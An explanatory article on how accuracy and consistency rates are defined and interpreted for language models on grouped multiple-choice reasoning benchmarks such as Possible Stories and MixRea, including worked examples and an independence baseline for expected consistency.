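# Consistency of language models on multiple-choice reasoning questions with stated and unstated information

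## Multiple-choice questions and the information they leave unstated

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and then writes text in reply to a prompt. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Many benchmarks use multiple choice so that a computer can mark the replies without judging prose. Some ask several questions about one short story, and vary which facts they state and which they leave the model to work out. Their makers report accuracy, the share of single questions that a model answers correctly, and a consistency rate, usually the share of stories on which it answers every question correctly. The consistency rate tends to be much lower than the accuracy, and some researchers take the gap as a sign that the model's reasoning is unstable.

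An item is one multiple-choice question, including its text and answer options. Test writers call the correct option the key and the wrong options distractors. Someone who guesses at random on an item with four options has a 25% chance of choosing the key, so a score near 25% on a test of such items is no evidence that the test taker understood anything.

On a four-option question, a guesser who can rule out one option is right a third of the time, and one who can rule out two is right half the time. Guessers can often rule out options because good distractors are hard to write. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009) examined 514 four-option items from nursing exams at a Hong Kong university. They counted a distractor as working if at least 5% of students chose it and weak students chose it more often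 than strong ones. Only 13.8% of the items had three working distractors, and 12.3% had none. A score above 25% can therefore come from weak distractors as well as from understanding.

### One story, four endings, several questions

A benchmark by Ashida and Sugawara (2022), *Possible Stories*, gets around weak distractors by using only options that could all be true. One of its stories concerns a gardener, Cindy, who plants vegetable seedlings. She knows that hungry groundhogs live in the area, so she puts up a short fence. The story can then end in four ways:

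- A: The groundhogs climb over the fence and eat the seedlings.
- B: The fence keeps out all the ground animals, but something still eats the vegetables.
- C: Cindy puts spikes on the fence, and they keep the groundhogs away.
- D: No groundhogs climb over, and Cindy has a good harvest in the fall.

The story doesn't establish which of these endings happens, so the correct answer depends on the question. When the question is which ending is most likely if there were other hungry animals, the answer is B, the only ending in which something other than a groundhog seems to be eating the vegetables. When the question is which outcome is most positive for Cindy's crops, the answer is D. (C is also positive, but only D mentions a harvest.) Both items use the same story and the same four endings, word for word. With the same endings, A would be the correct answer to "Which ending suggests that the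 fence was too short?" and C would be the correct answer to "In which ending does Cindy improve the fence?"

All the items built on one story form an item group. Ashida and Sugawara built theirs from five-sentence stories and kept each original ending (A in Cindy's story). Paid online workers wrote six to eight alternative endings per story, and the researchers kept three. Workers then wrote four questions per story, each with exactly one correct ending. Three workers answered each question, and the researchers kept it only if most of them chose the writer's answer. This left 4,533 questions on 1,313 stories, or about three and a half per group.

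The design keeps the options from giving away the answer, but it also reduces the need for the story. The researchers trained a language model on these items with parts of each item hidden. From the options alone it reached 29.1%, close to guessing, whereas the options alone were enough for 57.2% on CosmosQA, another benchmark of everyday reasoning. Hiding the story lowered accuracy only from 88.5% to 86.4%, while hiding the question lowered it to 33.4%. In Cindy's case, for example, a reader who saw only the question about the most positive outcome and the four endings would still choose D. In items like this, the question carries most of the information that decides the answer, so a model can do well while making little use of the story.

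### Moving a condition into the story

Suppose a test writer wants the answer to depend more on the story. The question about other hungry animals states the deciding fact, so the writer shortens it to "Which ending is most likely to happen after this?" and adds the sentence "Hungry crows lived nearby as well" to the story. The answer is still B, but the reader now has to notice the crows in the story, realize that a short fence does not stop a bird, and connect this with an ending that never mentions crows.

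In *MixRea*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with this kind of edit. They started from the *Possible Stories* questions and used the language model GPT-4o to work one question's storyline into the story with as few changes as possible.

Moving the fact from the question to the story also removes a hint that it matters. Mentioning other animals in the question implies that they are relevant, while the new story establishes only that they exist. Someone who now answers D may have overlooked the crows, or may have noticed them and decided that crows leave vegetables alone. The writer also has to check that B is still the correct answer. If the condition is removed from the question and nothing in the story replaces it, B is no better supported than the other endings, which makes the item invalid rather than difficult.

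### Three ways to leave a fact unstated

Explicit information is a fact that the item states and the question points to, like the other hungry animals in the original question. Implicit information is a fact that the right answer needs but that the reader must notice in the text or infer. The term "implicit information" covers at least three situations, in which the reader must do quite different things.

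The fact may appear plainly in the text while the question is about something else, as with the sentence about the crows. The reader can understand that sentence without special knowledge but needs a reason to think of it at the right moment.

Or the text may give only an indirect clue. If the writer had added "Each morning Cindy found black feathers between the rows", the reader would first have to infer that birds had been there, and then use that fact to answer the question. *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (2025) compares direct and indirect statements of facts about people's lives, and reports that GPT-4o-mini extracted the facts less accurately when they were stated indirectly.

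Finally, the fact may be missing from the item, so that the reader has to supply it from common knowledge. A well-known example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The asker wants to wash the car but never says that the car has to be there, and *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from two chatbots that recommend walking. Cindy's story leaves out a less obvious fact, that people grow vegetables in order to harvest them, and the choice of D over C relies on it.

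Indirect clues make answer keys harder to write because readers disagree about what a text implies. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, compared the inferences two language models drew from sentences with the judgments of online workers. The workers accepted most of the models' inferences but kept adding more of their own. The models seemed more cautious than people about texts rich in social detail, but less cautious about short factual texts. The answer key for an item that depends on an indirect clue therefore reflects the item writer's view of what counts as a fair inference. A model that misses the item may have reasoned badly, or it may have applied a different standard for what the text implies.

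*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) uses "implicit information" for the assumptions, conventions and detailed requirements that a user leaves out of a request, and says a good assistant should infer them or ask. A model can't ask about a multiple-choice question, so the question is a fair test only if nearly every competent reader would supply the missing fact unprompted. Most readers would supply the fact that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but not a particular user's preferred layout for a report.

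Reading researchers drew a similar distinction long before language models. Pearson, Hansen and Gordon (1979), in *The Effect of Background Knowledge on Young Children's Comprehension*, give the example of a king who prohibits public meetings because he is afraid of an uprising. They call "Why did the King prohibit public meetings?" textually explicit because the sentence contains the answer, and "Why was the King afraid of an uprising?" scriptally implicit because the reader has to draw on prior knowledge. Neither category obviously fits Cindy's crows, which are stated in the text but which the question doesn't bring to mind.

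### Versions instead of percentages

Studies rarely measure explicit information as a percentage that a researcher can adjust, although phrases like "the share of explicit information" suggest this. It is hard to see what the unit would be, since "Hungry crows lived nearby as well" could count as one fact or as three. Cai and colleagues describe their items as having varying distributions of explicit and implicit information, but they report average counts of 2.31 explicit and 2.07 implicit cues per story and compare four versions of the task.

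Researchers usually compare a few versions of an item. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use four versions of each scenario. In a scenario about moving a couch, one version states that the couch is too heavy to carry. Another adds an equally long remark about the color of its fabric, which is irrelevant to the answer. The second version is needed to tell whether a change in the answers came from the content of the added words or only from the added length.

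Each result therefore belongs to the particular change that produced it. An experiment by Pearson and colleagues shows how far a looser comparison can mislead. They wrote two forms of a passage about spiders and ten questions that stayed the same for both. Each form stated the answers to five of the questions and left out the answers to the other five. They illustrate the method with a sentence about a birthday cake: one form explains that John baked Mary a cake because it was her birthday, and the other says only that he baked it. Twenty second-graders took part and answered aloud. The average scores, out of five, were:

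| Questions | Passage states the answer | Passage omits the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 3.3 (form 1) | 2.3 (form 2) |
| Other five | 4.2 (form 2) | 3.1 (form 1) |

Within each row, where the questions are the same, the children answered about one fewer question in five correctly when the answer was left out. Someone who had only form 1 would have compared 3.3 with 3.1 and concluded that stating a fact makes almost no difference. Someone who had only form 2 would have compared 4.2 with 2.3 and found an effect nearly twice the real one. Both comparisons are misleading because the first five questions were harder. Any benchmark that compares one batch of "explicit" items with a different batch of "implicit" ones risks the same error.

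### Why testers group items

A model can get a single item right for more than one reason. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, collect examples of simple rules that raise scores on well-known benchmarks. In DROP, a reading test, "2" is the most frequent answer to questions that begin "How many". In SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the word "sleeping" almost never appears when the answer is "yes", so a model can learn to answer "no" when it sees the word. Neither rule requires understanding the text, and ordinary test items do not expose these rules because they have the same quirks as the training items.

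As a remedy, Gardner and colleagues propose making small edits to existing items that change the right answer. A model that relies on a quirk will usually keep its old answer and get the edited item wrong. They tried this on ten datasets, and models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the car wash question. A model that answers "drive" may have accounted for the need to have the car there, or it may favor driving in general. They distinguish between these explanations by asking a second question in which the car is not needed.

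Ashida and Sugawara cite contrast sets as the inspiration for their consistency score, but they vary the question and keep the text the same. A model that always picks the happiest ending would correctly choose D for the question about Cindy's most positive outcome, and that item alone couldn't distinguish it from a model that reads carefully. But it would also choose D for the question about the other hungry animals, which is wrong. No model that always picks the same ending can get both items right. The same is true for about 96% of the groups in the benchmark, because they have at least two different correct endings. Only 6.5% of the groups use all four endings as correct answers, so such a model can still get a fair number of individual items right.

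Passing a group of related questions does not prove that a model understands them. A model that passes all of Cindy's questions might still fail a new one. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their sets can reveal that a model has gone wrong near a given item but cannot confirm that it has things right, because nobody can write every relevant variation.

The result is harder to interpret when a model gets some items in a group right and others wrong. Suppose a model answers D to both of Cindy's questions, and only one answer is right. It may favor happy endings. It may have missed the condition about other animals, or taken it into account but assumed that the fence would stop them too. It may have made a slip that it would not repeat on a second try, or it may get a fair number of items wrong in general, including this one. These explanations call for different remedies, and several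 have little to do with reasoning, but a table of results records them all as an incomplete group.

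## How consistency rates are defined

Researchers use "consistency" in at least two ways. It can mean answering every question in a set correctly, or giving the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is correct. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) calls the term "overloaded". To interpret a consistency of 50%, the reader needs to know which answers the researchers compared and whether the answers had to be correct.

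### Getting every item right

Suppose a model answers three items on each of four stories, with these results:

| Story | Items right | Whole group right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | No |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | No |

The model gets 9 of the 12 items right, so its accuracy is 75%. Its all-correct consistency is:

all-correct consistency = groups with every item right ÷ all groups = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

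Ashida and Sugawara report this figure under the name "consistency", and so do Cai and colleagues.

A story earns no partial credit, so a model that misses one of its three items gets the same zero as a model that misses all three. Consistency therefore depends on how the errors are distributed across stories as well as on how many there are. With four stories and nine of the twelve items right, a split of 3, 3, 3 and 0 would give 75% consistency, and a split of 3, 2, 2 and 2 would give 25%. Whether 50% consistency is low for a model with 75% accuracy depends on the independence baseline, the consistency the model would reach if its errors fell on items at random.

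Accuracy and consistency also weight the stories differently. In Ashida and Sugawara's benchmark, 59.3% of the stories have four questions and 2.1% have only one. A story with four questions counts four times as much toward accuracy as a story with one. Both count equally toward consistency, although getting one question right is much easier than getting all four right.

Datasets differ in how much text the items in a group share. In *Possible Stories*, only the question changes. Cai and colleagues built 2,246 items from 673 original stories and grouped all the items that come from the same original. Each original story appears in about two edited versions on average, and the answer options change too. A model therefore has to answer correctly across several slightly different versions of a story to count as consistent on it.

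The all-or-nothing rule comes from contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed as a check on shortcuts. They describe a task as a map from every possible input to its right answer, with boundaries where the answer changes. A contrast set is a sample of inputs close to one test item, usually on the other side of a boundary. In one item, a Colonel Collins follows a normal progression once NASA has picked her as an astronaut, and the model has to put the two events in order. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. Gardner and colleagues have experts judge which inputs are close, rather than using a formula. A model has "contrast consistency" on a set if it gets every input in the set right.

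Researchers differ on whether the contrast set includes the original item. Johnson and Marasović include it, but they note that others sometimes use "contrast set" for the edited items alone. This choice can change the consistency rate. Suppose each of the four stories above had one original item and two edits, and the model's only error on story 3 was on the original. Leaving out the originals would then raise its consistency from 50% to 75%.

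### Giving the same answer every time

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, define consistency as behavior that stays the same when the input's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. They tested models on fill-in-the-blank sentences, using 328 paraphrases that cover 38 kinds of fact. For example, a model that completed both "Darwin was born in ..." and "Darwin's birthplace is ..." with "Paris" would be consistent by this definition, even though the answer is wrong.

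Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, measure both kinds of consistency on the same medical questions. They give each question to a model in seven versions with the same right answer. These are:

- the original question
- a version with the right option always in position D
- a version without the letters A to D
- a version with Roman numerals instead of letters
- a version that asks for the three incorrect options
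- a version in which "None of the provided options" replaces the right option
- an open question with no options at all.

They then calculate two rates:

ReAcc = questions right in all seven versions ÷ all questions

ReCon = questions with the same answer in all seven versions ÷ all questions

To apply either formula, the researchers have to match answers by content rather than by letter. For example, the right ending to the question about the other hungry animals near Cindy's garden is B. If a tester reorders the options so that this ending moves to D, a model that answers B and then D has kept its answer, while a model that answers B both times has changed it. In the version that asks for the three incorrect options, a model keeps its answer by leaving out the option it chose in the other versions.

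A model that answers a question correctly in all seven versions has also given the same answer each time. ReCon should therefore be at least as high as ReAcc, and the difference should be the share of questions on which the model repeats one wrong answer. GPT-5-mini had a ReAcc of 58.0% and a ReCon of 62.8%, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. This difference only approximates the share of repeated errors because, when an answer to the open question matches none of the original options, Cocchieri and colleagues may still accept it as right for ReAcc but treat it as inconsistent for ReCon.

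### Asking the same question again

Consistency can also be measured by asking a model the same question repeatedly. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers may differ between runs. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested models as customer service agents and proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that a model succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. They contrast it with pass@k ("pass at k"), the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@k suits programming tasks in which a tester can run every attempt and keep one that works, but it suits customer service less well because each customer sees only one attempt.

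To estimate pass^k, a researcher runs a task n times, counts the successes, c, and works out what share of all possible sets of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a model answers an item correctly in 8 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of these contain only right answers. Pass^3 for that item is therefore 47%. Pass@3 is 100%, because the model was wrong only twice, so any three runs must include a right answer.

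*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a simpler estimate, (c ÷ n)^k, which gives 51% for the same item. It does so because Yao and colleagues' formula gives zero whenever a model has fewer than k successes, even if the model could occasionally succeed k times in a row. The simpler estimate avoids this but tends to be too high. Two papers using different formulas could therefore report different values of pass^3 for the same runs.

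When the number of runs equals k, pass^k is just the share of items that the model gets right every time. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, use it in this form. They asked AI agents questions about hospital patients' records, with four possible verdicts, and repeated some of the cases three times. Because pass^k can't distinguish a model that keeps changing its answer from one that repeats the same error, they also report the agreement rate, the share of cases that get the same verdict every time. It has two parts:

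agreement rate = share right every time (pass^k) + share with the same wrong answer every time

Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict all three times on 64.2% of the cases and the same wrong verdict all three times on 15.5%. Its agreement rate is the sum of the two, 79.7%. About a fifth of that agreement was on wrong verdicts, which a reader can't tell from the total alone.

Repeated runs sometimes produce no usable answer, and researchers treat these runs differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts a technical failure as an unsuccessful attempt, whereas Chatrath and colleagues calculate consistency rates only on cases where every attempt produced a gradable verdict. A system prone to technical failures could therefore score worse under the first rule than under the second.

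### Allowing one exception in ten

Requiring the same answer in every run becomes stricter as the number of runs grows. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ask each multiple-choice question ten times and label it SURE if the model makes the same choice in at least nine runs, whether that choice is right or wrong. They considered requiring all ten excessive, and chose nine because they judged it equivalent to a source that gives the right answer 99% of the time.

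The nine-out-of-ten rule is more lenient than that comparison suggests. A model that gives its most common answer to a question 99% of the time will almost always pass, but less stable models will often pass too. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time has a 74% chance of giving it at least nine times in ten. If all ten answers had to match, its chance of passing would be only 35%. The nine-out-of-ten rule is about as strict for this model as running the question three times and requiring all three answers to match, which it would pass 73% of the time.

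Pinhanez and colleagues report two numbers for each model: the share of all questions that are SURE, and the share of those that the model gets right. Both are necessary because a model can be right on most of its SURE questions but have very few of them. At the most random setting they tried, the small model Llama-3-8B was right on 94% of its SURE questions, but only 11% of the questions were SURE. Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of all questions that the model answers both stably and correctly, about 10% in this case.

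### One set of answers, several consistency figures

The results for the four stories can also stand for four questions that a model answers three times each. The right answer to each question now stays the same, and the invented letters show what the model chose:

| Question | Right answer | Model's answers | Times right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, A, A | 3 |
| 2 | C | C, C, C | 3 |
| 3 | B | B, B, D | 2 |
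| 4 | D | A, D, A | 1 |

Suppose a second model does the same on questions 1 and 2 but answers B, B, B to question 3 and A, A, A to question 4. It also gets nine answers right. A third model gives the same wrong answer three times to every question.

Two more measures apply to these answers. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the ordinary success rate to show how much of a model's success persists across repeated attempts. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) alter the answer options of each question and calculate a Consistency Index, which equals 1 minus the difference between accuracy on the original questions and the share of questions that the model gets right in every version. For this index, the first answer to each question counts in the table as the answer to the original version.

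| Measure | Right 3, 3, 2, 1 times | Right 3, 3, 3, 0 times | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Right at least once (pass@3) | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Right most of the time | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Right every time (as in ReAcc and pass^3) | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Same answer every time (as in ReCon and the agreement rate) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Same wrong answer every time | 0% | 25% | 100% |
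| Pass^3 ÷ accuracy | 67% | 100% | Undefined |
| Consistency Index | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The nine-in-ten rule is missing because it needs ten runs. The simpler estimate of pass^3 would give the first model 58% instead of 50%.

The first model answers 50% of the questions correctly every time and gives the same answer every time on 50%. Different wrong letters would not change either figure, because a question with both right and wrong answers can't have three matching answers. The two measures can differ only when a model gets a question wrong every time, as the second model does on question 4. In that case, A, A, A counts as agreement and A, B, A does not, so a table that records only right and wrong answers is not enough to calculate an agreement rate.

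The third model scores 0% if "consistency" means being right every time and 100% if it means giving the same answer every time. Both figures are correct, but comparing one paper's 0% with another's 100% would be meaningless if the papers define consistency differently.

### When the right answer changes

An agreement rate is informative only if the right answer stays the same. When a test writer merely rewords a question or reorders its options, a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once. With contrast sets, the error is usually to keep the old answer. Here is what the original four stories might look like if the right answer changed from item to item:

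| Story | Right answers | Model's answers | Items right | Same answer every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | A, B, D | 3 | No |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B | 3 | No |
| 3 | B, D, A | B, D, D | 2 | No |
| 4 | D, B, A | B, B, B | 1 | Yes |

Accuracy is still 75% and all-correct consistency is still 50%. The agreement rate is 25%, and the only story that counts toward it is the one the model did worst on.

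In the *Possible Stories* benchmark, nearly every group has at least two different correct endings. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore have an all-correct consistency of 100% but an agreement rate of only 3.6%. A model that always chose the first ending would have an agreement rate of 100% while failing nearly every group.

Repeated letters mean even less in *MixRea*. Each option combines two endings, and Cai and colleagues shuffle the options, so the letter B may stand for different pairs of endings in two items from the same group. Matching options by content would not solve the problem, because the right pair usually changes between items, though it can stay the same when two items use the same pair of original questions with their roles swapped. Of the measures above, only those that require right answers make sense for such a group. Cai and colleagues describe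 consistency as producing "coherent reasoning outcomes", but the number they report is the share of groups with every item right.

Neither kind of measure gives credit for wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Johnson and Marasović give a pair of questions that ask which of two groups of plants, Marsilea and Brabejum, has more species and which has fewer. The right answers are Marsilea and then Brabejum. A model that answers Brabejum and then Marsilea is wrong twice and has changed its answer, so it scores zero on both all-correct consistency and agreement. Yet both answers follow from the same false premise that Brabejum has more species. To give credit for this, a researcher would have to work out which combinations of wrong answers are compatible, which is easy for "more" and "fewer" but much harder for four possible endings to a story.

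The same five IBM researchers defined consistency differently in two 2025 papers, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez and colleagues) and the paper that introduced the Consistency Index (Cavalin and colleagues). In the first, a model can have "answer consistency" on a question while getting it wrong every time. In the second, "response consistency" is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, so a model that is always wrong would score zero. Its Consistency Index would still be 100%, because it has no accuracy to lose when the test becomes stricter.

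## What consistency to expect from accuracy alone

In the earlier example, a model with 75% accuracy had an all-correct consistency of 50% on four stories with three items each. If its errors had fallen at random, its chance of getting all three items on a story right would have been 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, slightly below the observed 50%.

The same multiplication gives the independence baseline for any benchmark. If a model's accuracy is p and every group has k items:

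independence baseline = p^k

If the groups differ in size, the baseline is the average of p^k over all the groups. It falls quickly as groups get larger:

| Accuracy | Two items per group | Three items | Four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing among four options) | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 97% | 94% | 91% | 89% |

The first row shows the accuracy expected from random guessing on four-option items. With 3.34 items per group, the average in MixRea, a model whose errors fell at random would need an accuracy of about 97% to reach 90% consistency. The gap between accuracy and the baseline is widest for models with middling accuracy. With three items per group, it is 38 points at 60% accuracy but only 17 points at 90%, so the gap can narrow as a model's accuracy improves without any change in how its errors are distributed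 across groups.

The formula uses the same probability of a correct answer for every item. It still works when items differ in difficulty, as long as the hard ones are randomly distributed across stories. But suppose every story has one easy item and one hard item, which the model gets right 90% and 50% of the time, respectively. The chance of getting both right is 45%, while the formula gives 49% for the average accuracy of 70%. A benchmark with one deliberately hard item per story would therefore tend to produce scores below the baseline.

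### The highest and lowest possible consistency

When all groups are the same size, accuracy also sets hard limits on consistency. A failed group can hold at most k errors. Consistency is highest when the model misses every item in each group it fails, because the errors then take up as few groups as possible, a share of 1 − p. It is lowest when every error falls in a different group, which spoils a share of k(1 − p), or all of them if that comes to more than 1. So:

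larger of 0 and 1 − k(1 − p) ≤ consistency ≤ p

A model with 75% accuracy on groups of three items can get all three right in anywhere from 25% to 75% of the groups. At 60% accuracy the lower limit is zero, so a model could get most items right and still miss at least one in every group.

Consistency can exceed accuracy when group sizes vary. Suppose one story has a single item and another has three, and the model gets only the single item right. Its accuracy is 25% and its consistency is 50%.

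Varying the group sizes also raises the baseline. At 80% accuracy, groups of three have a baseline of 51%. If half the groups had one item and half had five, the average size would still be three, but the baseline would be 56%. Each extra item lowers the chance of a perfect group by less than the one before, so the large groups lose less than the small groups gain. Calculating p^k from the average group size therefore gives a baseline that is too low, unless all the groups are the same size.

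### Testing the baseline on Possible Stories

*Possible Stories*, the benchmark that includes Cindy's garden, allows a good test because its group sizes are public. It has 4,533 questions on 1,313 stories. Ashida and Sugawara give a rounded percentage for each group size, and only one set of whole numbers fits those percentages and totals: 27 stories with one question, 130 with two, 378 with three and 778 with four. The sizes differ because the checks removed 13.8% of the questions, most often when checkers thought several endings fit. Ashida and Sugawara kept 15% of the data for testing, or 671 questions on 196 stories.

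The human scores of 92.5% accuracy and 76.5% consistency come from workers who had not helped check the questions. The same three workers answered all the questions on a story, and their majority answer counted, so the scores are for panels of three, not individuals. If the three made errors independently, each would need to be right only about 83% of the time for the panel to reach 92.5% accuracy.

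Ashida and Sugawara compared these panels with language models that were strong in 2022 and are now of historical interest. Some had trained on the benchmark's own training questions, some on RACE, a large set of English exam questions, and some on both. They also compared the panels with four simple rules. Two rules picked the most predictable ending according to an older model, GPT-2 for one and GPT-Neo for the other. The third picked the ending closest in meaning to the rest of the text, and the fourth picked the ending that the text most strongly implied. The paper does not report the consistency expected from accuracy alone, so the last column below is calculated here from its accuracy figures and the group sizes above.

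| Test taker | Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | None | 92.5% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| DeBERTa-large | Both | 92.1% | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| DeBERTa-large | Benchmark | 88.5% | 67.3% | 65.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | Both | 83.5% | 55.6% | 54.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | Benchmark | 81.7% | 49.5% | 50.4% |
| DeBERTa-base | Benchmark | 81.5% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
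| RoBERTa-base | Benchmark | 72.0% | 30.6% | 33.3% |
| BERT-large | Benchmark | 62.6% | 20.4% | 21.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | RACE | 60.2% | 19.9% | 18.9% |
| BERT-base | Benchmark | 57.3% | 16.3% | 16.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | RACE | 50.5% | 13.8% | 11.1% |
| DeBERTa-base | RACE | 45.3% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Closest meaning | Rule | 37.3% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| Most predictable (GPT-2) | Rule | 30.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
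| Most predictable (GPT-Neo) | Rule | 29.5% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Most strongly implied | Rule | 23.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

None of the sixteen consistency scores is more than 2.7 points from its baseline, and the average difference is about 0.1 points. The human panels beat the best model without benchmark training by 32 points on accuracy and 57 points on consistency. The formula predicts the consistency gap from the accuracy gap, so the larger gap need not reflect a separate weakness in the model. *Possible Stories Dataset*, the web page for the data (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022), lists a later result of 80.8% accuracy and 51.0% consistency for Flan-T5 XXL, which had no training on the benchmark. That consistency is also close to its baseline of 48.6%.

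The test is not precise enough to rule out a weak tendency for errors to fall on the same stories, because the margin of error with 196 stories is as much as seven points. The test stories also average 3.42 questions each, compared with 3.45 in the full dataset.

Questions with the same story and the same four endings behave almost as if they were unrelated, possibly because two tendencies cancel out. A confusing story makes errors on all its questions more likely, which raises consistency for a given accuracy. But a preference for one kind of ending, such as a happy one, produces a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to the next, which lowers consistency. The second effect was extreme when Ashida and Sugawara hid the questions. All the items on a story then looked the same, so a model had no basis for changing its answer. DeBERTa-large, trained on both sets, still got 31.8% of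 the items right, but its consistency was 1.9%, below the baseline of 3.2%.

### MixRea scores above the baseline

The best model on MixRea, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an accuracy of 67.9% and a consistency of 42.8%. Cai and colleagues give the average group size of 3.34 but not the number of groups of each size, so the baseline can only be a range. These are again new calculations, each for groups that average 3.34 items:

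| Assumed group sizes | Baseline |
|---|---|
| All equal | 27% |
| A mix of 2 and 6 | 34% |
| A mix of 2 and 12 | 40% |

A group can have at most twelve items, because each MixRea item combines two of a story's four original questions, one asked openly and one worked into the story, and four questions can form only twelve such ordered pairs. If every story has at least two items, the baseline cannot exceed 40%, whatever the mix of group sizes.

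The last mix is also unrealistic. A group of twelve requires four different hidden facts, and the stories average only 2.07. If every story has at least two, as the paper seems to imply, then at most 7% have more than two. A story with two hidden facts can have at most six items. The first two rows are therefore much better guides than the third.

Gemini 2.5 Pro thus got whole stories right more often than its accuracy alone would predict. Cai and colleagues point to the gap between accuracy and consistency, typically more than 25 points, as a sign that models lack stability. But random errors would have given this model a larger gap than it had, about 40 points with equal groups and 34 with the mix of 2 and 6.

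A model of clustered questions gives an idea of how strongly the errors cluster. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, let a language model find some passages easier than others, so that each passage has its own accuracy around the overall accuracy p. A number d controls how alike the passages are, with larger values making them more alike. Under these assumptions, the chance that the next answer on a passage is right, after j right answers and no wrong ones, is:

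(d × p + j) ÷ (d + j)

With p at 67.9% and d at 2, the first answer on a story has a 67.9% chance of being right. If every earlier answer is right, the chance rises to 78.6% for the second, 84.0% for the third and 87.2% for the fourth. Multiplying these gives a 45% chance of getting a group of three all right and a 39% chance for a group of four. If about two thirds of MixRea's groups had three items and the rest had four, the expected consistency would be 42.8%, matching the observed figure. In this model, d = 2 corresponds to a correlation of one third between any two answers on the same story. With the mix of 2 and 6 items, a correlation of about one quarter would be enough to match the observed figure.

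### Why answers about one story go together

Designers of educational tests have long had to deal with this problem. They call a set of items that share a passage or a figure a testlet. Their statistical models usually assume local independence, which Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Modeling of Local Dependence*, define for right and wrong answers. For two items it means:

P(both right, given ability) = P(first right, given ability) × P(second right, given ability)

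The words "given ability" matter because able students get more items right than weak ones, which makes answers to any two items correlated across a whole class. Local dependence is the correlation that remains among students of equal ability. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) describes it as common among reading questions on the same passage. Ignoring it makes a test look more precise and reliable than it is, according to *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*.

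A high consistency rate does not necessarily indicate local dependence. Models of test results usually give each item its own difficulty, so a passage with four hard questions need not violate local independence. The independence baseline uses one accuracy for all items, so consistency will exceed it on a benchmark with some hard stories and some easy ones, even if the answers within each story are independent. Distinguishing local dependence from differences in difficulty would require estimating each item's difficulty, for example from many models or repeated runs.

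Several things could cause answers on the same story to go together:

- **Shared text and options.** In one of Ashida and Sugawara's stories, a family takes a trip to a beach. Two of the questions ask for the most negative ending and the ending with the most conflict, and the answer to both is the one in which the children fight. The researchers suggest that DeBERTa-large had trouble deciding whether this was worse than never seeing a new friend again. A model that gets this comparison wrong could easily miss both questions.
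- **Difficulty.** Some stories have confusing plots, or depend on knowledge that a model lacks.
- **Wrong answer keys.** MixRea uses many original questions more than once. Its 2,246 items draw on 1,554 distinct questions for the open part and 1,391 for the hidden part, so one doubtful key can spoil several items on the same story.
- **A stable grasp of some stories.** A model may understand one situation well enough to answer anything about it and misunderstand another completely.

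MixRea's construction alone could account for much of the excess. Suppose a story has two items that use the same two original questions, with the open and hidden roles swapped. If success depends only on whether the model can answer both original questions, it will get both items right or both wrong. Its consistency on such stories would then equal its accuracy, the highest possible value. Hiding a fact may well affect the answer, but the swapped items still have much in common.

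The size of the excess doesn't show what caused it. Noventa and colleagues note that different mechanisms can generate the same amount of dependence. Here, flawed answer keys in the benchmark could produce the same excess as a model that understands some of the stories well.

### Error bars for grouped items

A benchmark contains only some of the stories its makers could have written, and another selection would give slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason, and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side is the usual 95% margin. For a consistency rate, each story counts as one result, right or wrong:

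standard error = √(c × (1 − c) ÷ number of stories)

Here c is the consistency. When c is 42.8% on 673 stories, the margin is ±3.7 points, for a range of 39.1% to 46.5%. That range excludes the baselines of 27% and 34% but includes the 40% from the unrealistic mix.

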